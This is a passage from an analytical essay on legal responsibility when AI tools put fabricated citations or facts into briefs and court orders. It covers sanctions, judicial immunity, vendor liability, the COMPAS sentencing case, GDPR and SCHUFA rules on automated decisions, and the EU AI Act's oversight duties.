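Fines vary. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing unverified AI-generated briefing and not being frank about it afterwards. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeal court imposed a $10,000 fine over briefs full of invented quotations. It refused to award the other side costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the invented quotations either, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*.

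Lawyers who file false citations can owe more for their opponents' legal fees than in fines. In Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, a federal case in Oklahoma, the judge found 28 false or misleading citations in 11 filings (Oklahoma Bar Association, *It Is About Trust*). The lawyers had to pay $6,000 in sanctions and more than $23,000 towards their opponents' fees (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory*, 2025). In at least one other case, the total has passed $100,000.

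Would a typical fine persuade a busy lawyer to check? Suppose that checking the ten citations in a brief takes two hours, worth $600. At the lower of the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, an unchecked brief has about a 12% chance of containing a false citation. If courts notice half of these briefs and fine the lawyer $5,000, then:

expected fine = 12% × 50% × $5,000 = $300

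The expected cost of the fine is half the cost of checking. If the $29,000 from Mattox replaces the fine, the expected cost is $1,740, which makes checking clearly worthwhile. The prices and the detection rate are invented, but they suggest that fines of the usual size deter less than legal costs, publicity and the risk of losing the right to practise.

Courts have begun to use that last threat. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed nonexistent citations. One lawyer on each side had used AI without checking, and another had signed electronically without reading the result. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp". The sanctions included fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year disqualification from practising in the district, according to Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels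 trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026). A sanction in one state can also lead to discipline in another. In May 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer because a federal court in Alabama had sanctioned him over fabricated citations in two motions (Darby (2026), in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves*).

Penalizing a lawyer does not repair the client's case. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, was handling the appeal of a man serving life for murder when he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony and witnesses. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board, according to International Business Times Australia's *New Mexico Lawyer Fined $5,000 and Held in Contempt*. A public defender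 took over the appeal, the only one of these measures that helped the client. Checking the witnesses' names against the transcript would have exposed the problem and requires no legal database.

People who represent themselves have no professional licence at risk, but a court can reject their filings. In September 2026 a federal judge in Colorado struck out a self-represented man's objections because they misdescribed cases, and refused to let him file a corrected version, according to National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*. That may harm him more than a fine would have harmed a lawyer. A month earlier, a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to pay their opponents' legal fees, according to *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026).

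### A dog, a Reddit article and a signed order

A false citation gains authority once a judge signs a document that contains it. The clearest example is Campos v. Munoz, a California dispute over a dog called Kyra. The appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces how the citation passed from one person to the next.

A paralegal friend sent Leslie Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody. It described "Marriage of Twigg" as a watershed decision of the California Supreme Court. No such decision exists, and the citation leads to a criminal case. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer representing her for free, cited Twigg and a second false case in a letter to the lawyer of Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Munoz then cited Twigg in her declaration to the court. Torres's lawyer did not look it up. After the hearing, the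 commissioner acting as judge asked Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling, a common practice in busy courts. The lawyer put both false cases into the draft, and the commissioner signed it.

Torres appealed and eventually pointed out that the cases did not exist. Bonar insisted that they did and supplied more false details of Twigg, including a decision date. She later conceded that she might have got them from an AI tool. She explained that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were part of the court's official record.

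The appeal court had "no difficulty" finding that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses their discretion, but it upheld the order. Torres had forfeited the objection because his own lawyer had drafted the text and never raised the problem. Bonar had to pay $5,000 and report herself to the State Bar. In its opinion, the court imposed no consequence on the commissioner beyond the finding of error.

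James Mixon, managing attorney at another California appeal court, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that fabricated authority in a ruling should lead to automatic reversal, because nobody can review reasoning that rests on cases that don't exist. A Georgia appeal court reversed an order on similar grounds in 2025. The argument is strong when the false case came from the judge or the winning side. Applied to Campos, though, it would let the losing side's lawyer leave a fake citation in a draft order to secure a reversal on appeal. Denying automatic reversal to the party who wrote the draft would remove that incentive and keep most of the rule's protection.

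The forfeiture rule also depends on the opponent staying silent. In another California case, H.C. v. Contreras, the opposing lawyer "directly and swiftly" told the trial court about the errors, but the judge still relied on a fictitious case (Volokh (2026), in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*).

Since September 2025, California has told judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material they use. On its face, that standard covers only judges who use AI or whose staff do. The Campos court said in a footnote added a week after its decision that judges who use no AI need to check the citations in lawyers' draft orders just as carefully. Bernard Barmann, a supervising judge in California, takes the same view in *Don't sign blind* (2026).

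In a Georgia murder case, the trial court refused Hannah Payne a new trial in an order that cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the points they were cited for. The court apparently copied these citations from the prosecutor's draft, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, first told the state's supreme court that somebody had revised her draft. She later admitted using AI to write it, and the supreme court suspended her (ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*).

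### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

In these cases a lawyer had introduced the false material, but in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch it came from the judge's own chambers. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and reported, without evidence, that three colleges had already cancelled programmes (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

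The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from public view and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original filing date. When the state asked him to restore the original to keep the record complete, he refused. He called the errors "clerical" and relied on a procedural rule that lets judges correct minor mistakes without changing the substance of a ruling. "No further explanation is warranted," he wrote, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

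In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked for an explanation, Wingate (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" and that his chambers had posted an early draft before the usual checks. By "clerical", he had meant a failure to confirm information, not a flaw in the core legal reasoning. He had since arranged for a second clerk to review every draft and for staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

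That defence has two weaknesses. First, a clerical slip is normally a departure from what the judge meant to write, such as a wrong date or a missing word. Invented declarations serve as evidence in a ruling, and a judge who removes them needs to say why the result still stands. Second, Wingate's corrected order still contained a false citation to a Fourth Circuit case, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk. Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but his October letter does not mention it. Passages in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) show that he had meanwhile incorporated the corrected order into a longer-lasting injunction.

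The Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction on October 22, 2026, and ordered the trial court to give the case to another judge. National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's reasons at length. Under the main test for reassigning a case, an appeal court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views that turned out to be wrong, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and whether the duplicated work would outweigh that benefit. On the first point, the panel noted that Wingate had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should survive without them. It reasoned that a judge would be tempted after such an embarrassment to prove he had been right all along. It also thought that sending the case back to him would reduce public respect for the courts, and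 that avoiding this justified the duplicated work.

AI was not the only reason the panel reassigned the case. The panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. It suggested that he, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had bent the law to suit a policy. That accusation is harder to support than the rest, since a clerk's unchecked draft is enough to explain the invented facts. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case. The ruling therefore shows that fabricated material can be part of the reason a judge is removed from a case, but not that it would be enough without the legal errors.

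### Why judges seldom pay

The panel imposed no fine on Wingate. A lawyer who had filed the same document could have faced a fine, a bar referral and a claim from the client.

A person who loses a case because of a judge's mistake generally can't sue the judge. In the United States, judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule even to an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The usual justification is that every case has a loser, and a judge who could be sued would have a reason to favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. American courts generally extend the protection to law clerks who help with rulings.

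The immunity leaves three remedies, and each has gaps. An appeal can correct the result, but someone has to pay for it, and in Fitch it took 14 months. Reassignment protects the rest of the case but compensates no one. In both, the burden falls largely on the parties. The teachers, students and parents who won the injunction did not write the order, but they lost their protection and must start again before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the legal errors.

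The third remedy is discipline, which is usually a poor fit for wrong rulings. Federal law excludes complaints directly about the merits of a decision, so that losing parties can't use them as a second appeal. A judge who signs an order citing invented cases without checking them arguably raises a separate question of diligence. An Oklahoma inquiry may help distinguish the two. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a state judge told an Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Unlike Wingate, he had done the research himself. Oklahoma has a council that examines complaints about judges, and NonDoc (2025) reported that a judge there was reprimanded in a case unrelated to AI.

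Courts also make citation errors without AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided against a special rule on AI and issued a notice that "I used AI" would be no excuse. As National Law Review points out, the notice cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals, apparently because someone had typed 6 instead of 46. A law firm and another judge repeated the mistake, and it was still on the court's website two years later. Readers tend to trust a court's citations, so errors in rulings spread further than errors in briefs.

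### Vendors and institutions

A judge can fine the lawyers and parties in a case, but the company that made the software is usually neither. A lawyer would have to bring a separate claim to recover anything from the company, and the contract normally disclaims any promise of accuracy, tells users to check the output, and caps the vendor's liability. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users, for example, set the cap at $100 or the fees of the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Suppose a small firm pays $200 a month for a tool whose contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, and a false citation costs the firm the $29,000 from Mattox. The firm could recover at most $2,400, about 8% of the loss, and only if it overcame the disclaimer.

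The client has no contract with the vendor, and in many US states negligence law does not cover purely financial losses between strangers. The vendor can also argue that the lawyer's failure to check caused the harm. Suing the lawyer for malpractice is much simpler, so the strict duty on the person who signs helps protect the vendor from liability for errors in its product's output.

Legal claims over advertising look more promising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had promoted itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. A legal research company runs a similar risk if it promises citations free of hallucinations when its own tests have found some.

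People may have a better case when a system makes false claims about them than when they use its output. In June 2026 a Munich court held that Google can be directly liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, RT reported, and Google said it would appeal. The court rejected the idea that the answers merely collect other people's content. Its reasoning could matter if a legal tool invents a conviction for a real person, but it would not obviously help a lawyer who had agreed to check the tool's output. New European Union rules that treat software as a product apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover a fine or a lost lawsuit.

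A court that buys a tool can negotiate terms that a small firm cannot. It could insist on testing the tool on its own files, keeping records of the tool's output, and getting notice before the vendor changes the model. California courts that allow generative AI must also have a policy requiring judges and staff to take reasonable steps to verify its output. The rule does not specify how much time they should get for this, and the Los Angeles court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each default judgment.

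If the policy fails, suing the court is difficult. Judicial immunity does not normally cover administrative acts such as buying software, but American states have their own immunity, which they must waive before anyone can claim damages. Other countries can be more open to such claims. In Spain, Stefany González Escarraman's family won a case against the state after VioGén and the police had rated her risk negligible.

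### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised in because of automation. Much of the public account still centred on pilot error.

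Some legal workers sign for machine-assisted decisions under conditions they don't fully control. A Spanish police officer formally decides a woman's risk level but can't lower the rating given by VioGén, the risk-assessment system, and may have another woman waiting to be seen. A court attorney who approves 15 files an hour with an AI assistant did not choose the tool or the pace. If either misses an error and there is an inquiry, their name will be on the file.

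The usual reply is that somebody has to be responsible, and a clear duty to check keeps responsibility in one place. In Campos, responsibility was spread across several people. Bonar trusted her cousin's article and later the court's record, Torres's lawyer copied Bonar's cases, and the commissioner trusted the lawyer's draft, so each could say that someone else should have checked. A rule that anyone who signs must check would have stopped the error at any of these steps.

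That reply is convincing for citations, because they are quick to check (looking up Twigg takes a minute) and the person who signs usually controls the checking. The lawyers in Mata and Withers were not crumple zones in Elish's sense, since nothing prevented them from reading the cases. The reply is much weaker when a proper check would mean redoing the work, as with a draft ruling that leaves out a witness, or when an employer allows too little time to check.

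Responsibility can also fall on more than one person. Ayinde and Opinion 512 keep the duty on the lawyer who signs and place another on those who run the firm. Fitch shows why the second duty matters. Wingate's letter attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight" and mentioned action over the law clerk's conduct, which shifted some of the blame to a junior employee. The panel put it back on the judge, who had the power to decide how his chambers checked drafts. The equivalent for police forces and benefits agencies would be to ask managers how much time and information they gave the official before asking why the official agreed with the machine.

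### Review that reassures without checking

Courts that adopt these tools often promise that a person will review every result. This promise may make using a machine seem fairer even if the reviewer only glances at each case, because people outside the court can't see how careful the review was.

If a glance reassures people as much as a careful reading, a court gains nothing in perceived fairness by requiring the careful reading. That would be convenient for a court that wants the public to accept its software, but a problem for anyone who relies on public trust to keep the court honest. The evidence on over-reliance gives little reason to expect a glance to catch the machine's errors.

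A court that promises review should be able to show what the review consists of. It could publish how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they open the source documents. It could also add known errors to a sample of practice files and report the share that reviewers catch, because a signed form looks the same whether the reviewer catches 30% of errors or 90%.

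## The right to reasons, challenge and human oversight

A person harmed by a flawed decision needs to learn what part a machine played, correct any mistakes about them, and have the decision reviewed by someone with the power to change it. Punishing whoever signed the decision does little for that person. How much the law helps them depends on the country and on whether a court, the police or a benefits office made the decision.

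### Eric Loomis and the secret weights

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools". He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

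Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, for three reasons. He couldn't test its accuracy, because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. The score described people with similar records, but he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

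Loomis based his secrecy argument on Gardner v. Florida, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record listed in the report, such as the number of earlier arrests.

That answer covers only mistakes in the inputs. A defendant who sees the inputs can correct a wrong number of arrests, but can't find out whether the correction would change the score or whether the formula gives arrests too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the judges, too, had struggled to understand COMPAS after turning down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

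On the second point, the court accepted that a sentence determined by group data would raise a due process problem. But it reasoned that a judge who weighs the score with other facts still sentences an individual. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. On the third point, it held that including sex makes the scores more accurate for both men and women. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, the usual way to challenge discrimination.

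### What a judge may do with the score

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

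These limits are hard to apply together. Diverting someone from prison because of a low score means using the score to decide whether to imprison them, and a person with a higher score loses the chance to be diverted.

In Wisconsin, any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must warn judges in writing that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. This background is useful, but the same text accompanies every score, so it can't help a judge tell a good score from a bad one.

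The requirement of independent reasons also gives defendants little protection. Loomis's judge mentioned the COMPAS score when ruling out probation, but he later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the higher court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Most sentencing judges have other reasons on record and could give the same explanation, which a defendant has almost no way to disprove.

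### Later American cases

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Later decisions elsewhere have mostly concerned defendants' access to their assessments. In State v. Walls (2017), a Kansas appeal court found a due process violation because a man could not see the full assessment that had determined his probation conditions. The decision gave him access to the questions and answers, which is roughly what Loomis already had. In State v. Gordon (2018), Iowa's highest court refused to consider a due process objection because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A defence lawyer there therefore has to object before anyone knows how much the score will matter.

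Two cases outside sentencing went further on trade secrets. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because they could not check the ratings that a private company's formula gave them. He reasoned that if an algorithm's secrecy makes a fair procedure impossible, the public body should stop using the algorithm, and the company can keep its secret. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's experts examine the source code of DNA software under an order that kept the code confidential.

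Pickett shows that a court can let the defence examine a formula without making it public. But that case concerned trial evidence. The normal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the Loomis court did not consider whether COMPAS would meet the scientific standard for expert evidence. A defendant may therefore have a better chance of examining software that helps to convict them than software that influences their sentence.

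### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) approaches the problem through rights over personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Another article entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

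The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could seemingly avoid this restriction by having an employee confirm each result, but the EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

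The Court wanted to close a gap that could leave a score unexplained. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have to explain it if the agency were only preparing the lender's decision.

An official who almost always follows a score may not be relying on it much. Suppose two benefits officials each refuse 95 of 100 claimants with a low score. Without the score, the first would have refused 90 of them and the second 40. The score changed at least 55 of the second official's decisions but perhaps only five of the first's, so only the second draws strongly on it in any useful sense. A claimant who sees the 95% has a reason to ask questions, but only the agency could find out what its officials would have done without the score.

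SCHUFA also involved two organisations, whereas a benefits agency may calculate the score and make the decision itself. The agency would then have the information, so the gap that worried the Court would not arise. But guidance from European data protection authorities treats token human involvement as no involvement, and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. It would be strange if an agency could avoid Article 22 by doing both jobs. Even under Article 22, the agency can keep the tool if a law authorises its use and provides safeguards.

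When police, prisons and other authorities prevent or prosecute crime or carry out sentences, a 2016 directive applies instead of the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it restricts solely automated decisions, and where a law allows such decisions, it requires at least a right to human intervention. Its right of access does not include information about the logic involved. In SCHUFA, the court did not decide whether its test applies under the directive, so it is uncertain whether the test would help someone contest a VioGén or RisCanvi rating. The woman may want to contest a low VioGén rating because it gives her fewer patrols, and the man may want to contest a high one because it brings checks on his movements.

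### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice explained the right to information in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An acceptable explanation could show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

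The judgment also deals with trade secrets. A company that withholds information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's in that case. National law can't impose a general ban on access. Under that approach, a judge could have examined the COMPAS weights even if Loomis could not. But a European in Loomis's position, or one refused parole, would probably fall under the directive on criminal justice, which gives weaker rights. Their right to an explanation would be less clear than that of the customer refused a cheap phone contract.

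### Which legal tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and helping a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that assesses someone already convicted is usually allowed, because the assessment also rests on verifiable facts, but it is high-risk.

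The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | Improving the style of a judge's finished draft |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Searching case law by keyword |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting new claims by type |
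| Estimating whether a defendant will reoffend | Predicting where burglaries are likely |

Some tools in the right-hand column avoid high-risk status through an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. A system that collects and sorts a person's previous convictions for an official is preparatory, but one that recommends a result in a particular case is not. Any system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its task. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final, and they acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

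Meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't change a system's classification under the AI Act. A company therefore can't avoid the Act's high-risk rules by telling judges to check the output. The AI Act's approach is better for tools like Learned Hand, which drafts rulings that a judge must review.

The European Commission treats a system that compiles a chronology from the evidence as outside the high-risk category, because the system organises the material without evaluating it. This exclusion is doubtful, because a chronology that leaves out an important message can mislead a judge as badly as a poor draft, and the judge is less likely to notice. Tools for the parties' lawyers are also outside the category, even though their output may end up in a judgment.

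Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. VioGén lets officers raise a rating but never lower it, which is hard to reconcile with the power to reverse an output. Spain could defend the rule as protection for victims, or argue that VioGén's fixed formula is not an AI system.

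Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers most high-risk uses, including those in courts and policing, though other laws can restrict it.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of this is not yet in force. The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors.

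| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2, 2025, but weaker since July 27, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for courts, police and benefits, including human oversight | From December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' existing systems, if their design does not change significantly | By August 2, 2030 |

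A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. VioGén and RisCanvi would have the same deadline if they count as AI systems and their designs stay much the same.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The omnibus did not postpone the chapter it is in, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. The more likely reading is that nobody can rely on the right before then.

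The duty to train staff has also changed. Gültekin-Várkonyi took it to require courts and other legal organisations to assess their staff's competence and draw up a curriculum. The European Parliament and Council now require only measures that support staff's knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. For now, anyone challenging a score in the EU relies mainly on data protection law and on the ordinary duties of courts and public bodies to give reasons.

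### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits most such decisions by default, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

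The British test and the SCHUFA test could lead to different results. An official might spend half an hour on each file, then adopt the score nearly every time because it usually seems right. Her work looks like meaningful involvement under the British test, but a European court applying SCHUFA might find that she draws strongly on the score. An official who approves each score after a glance should fail both tests.

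Neither test fully covers the selection of files for review. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests for benefit advances, but it can point out that staff decide every flagged request. To challenge the flag, a claimant would have to show that selection for review is itself a significant decision, perhaps because the delay left them without money for food.

### Ben Green's objection

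Most of these rules assume that a person can recognise a machine's mistake. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argued that they let agencies use flawed tools as long as people oversee them, although the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. The oversight then protects no one, but it makes the tool look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

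Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, reaches a similar conclusion about VioGén and RisCanvi, calling human oversight a "legitimising fiction" where institutions do not protect officials who disagree. Officials' fear of blame is a real problem, but the article goes too far in claiming to have established that oversight under the AI Act fails in practice. It relies on existing audits and theory, and the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. It also cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments as evidence of automation bias, which those experiments did not find.

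The best reply to Green is that how well oversight works depends on the task and the design, so agencies can test and improve it. Child-welfare staff were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and law students caught most of the Default Assistant's mistakes when it linked each answer to the file. Agencies could run a test by planting known errors in practice cases, but they would need a reasonably large number of errors. If staff caught 16 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. If they caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

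Such a test works well when the right answer is known, for example whether a debt claim includes the date of the last payment. It works less well for predictions. An agency can plant another person's conviction in a defendant's record and see whether the judge notices, but it can't plant a wrong prediction about an individual, because a 30% risk is compatible with either outcome. Green's objection is strongest for risk scores, because overseers have the least to check them against.

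Green also wants evidence about oversight, so the remaining dispute is largely about what to do until that evidence exists. Keeping a tool out can also cause harm, such as longer waits for benefits or more debt judgments that nobody examines properly. That harm may justify a closely monitored trial of a tool that finds pages in a file. Experimenting with someone's liberty is harder to justify, especially when the person can't see how the score works.

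### An explanation is not a legal reason

Even a perfect explanation of a score leaves something out. The Public Safety Assessment's point values are public, so a lawyer can show a 21-year-old defendant how many points his age and a pending charge each added to his score. The Court of Justice described this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

A risk score doesn't justify jailing a 21-year-old defendant. A judge has to connect the facts to a legal rule, for instance by finding that the law allows detention only if no milder condition would protect the public, and that weekly reporting would not be enough in this case. The defendant's age raised his score, but a judge could hardly give it as a reason for keeping him in jail.

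The defendant needs both because they expose different mistakes. The explanation might reveal that the pending charge belongs to another man with the same name, so he can correct the data. Without it, he may not find out that a false entry made the judge more cautious. He also needs the reason to argue about the law, since it might show that the judge never considered weekly reporting.

Loomis received reasons for his sentence but no explanation of how COMPAS had calculated his risk. The Austrian customer was entitled to an explanation, but the phone company needed no legal reason to turn her down. Article 86 requires some explanation of the system's role and some reasons for the decision. However, a score or draft can influence judges without their noticing, so they may not know what role it played. If judges recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score, a court could at least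 tell a defendant whether the decision changed afterwards.
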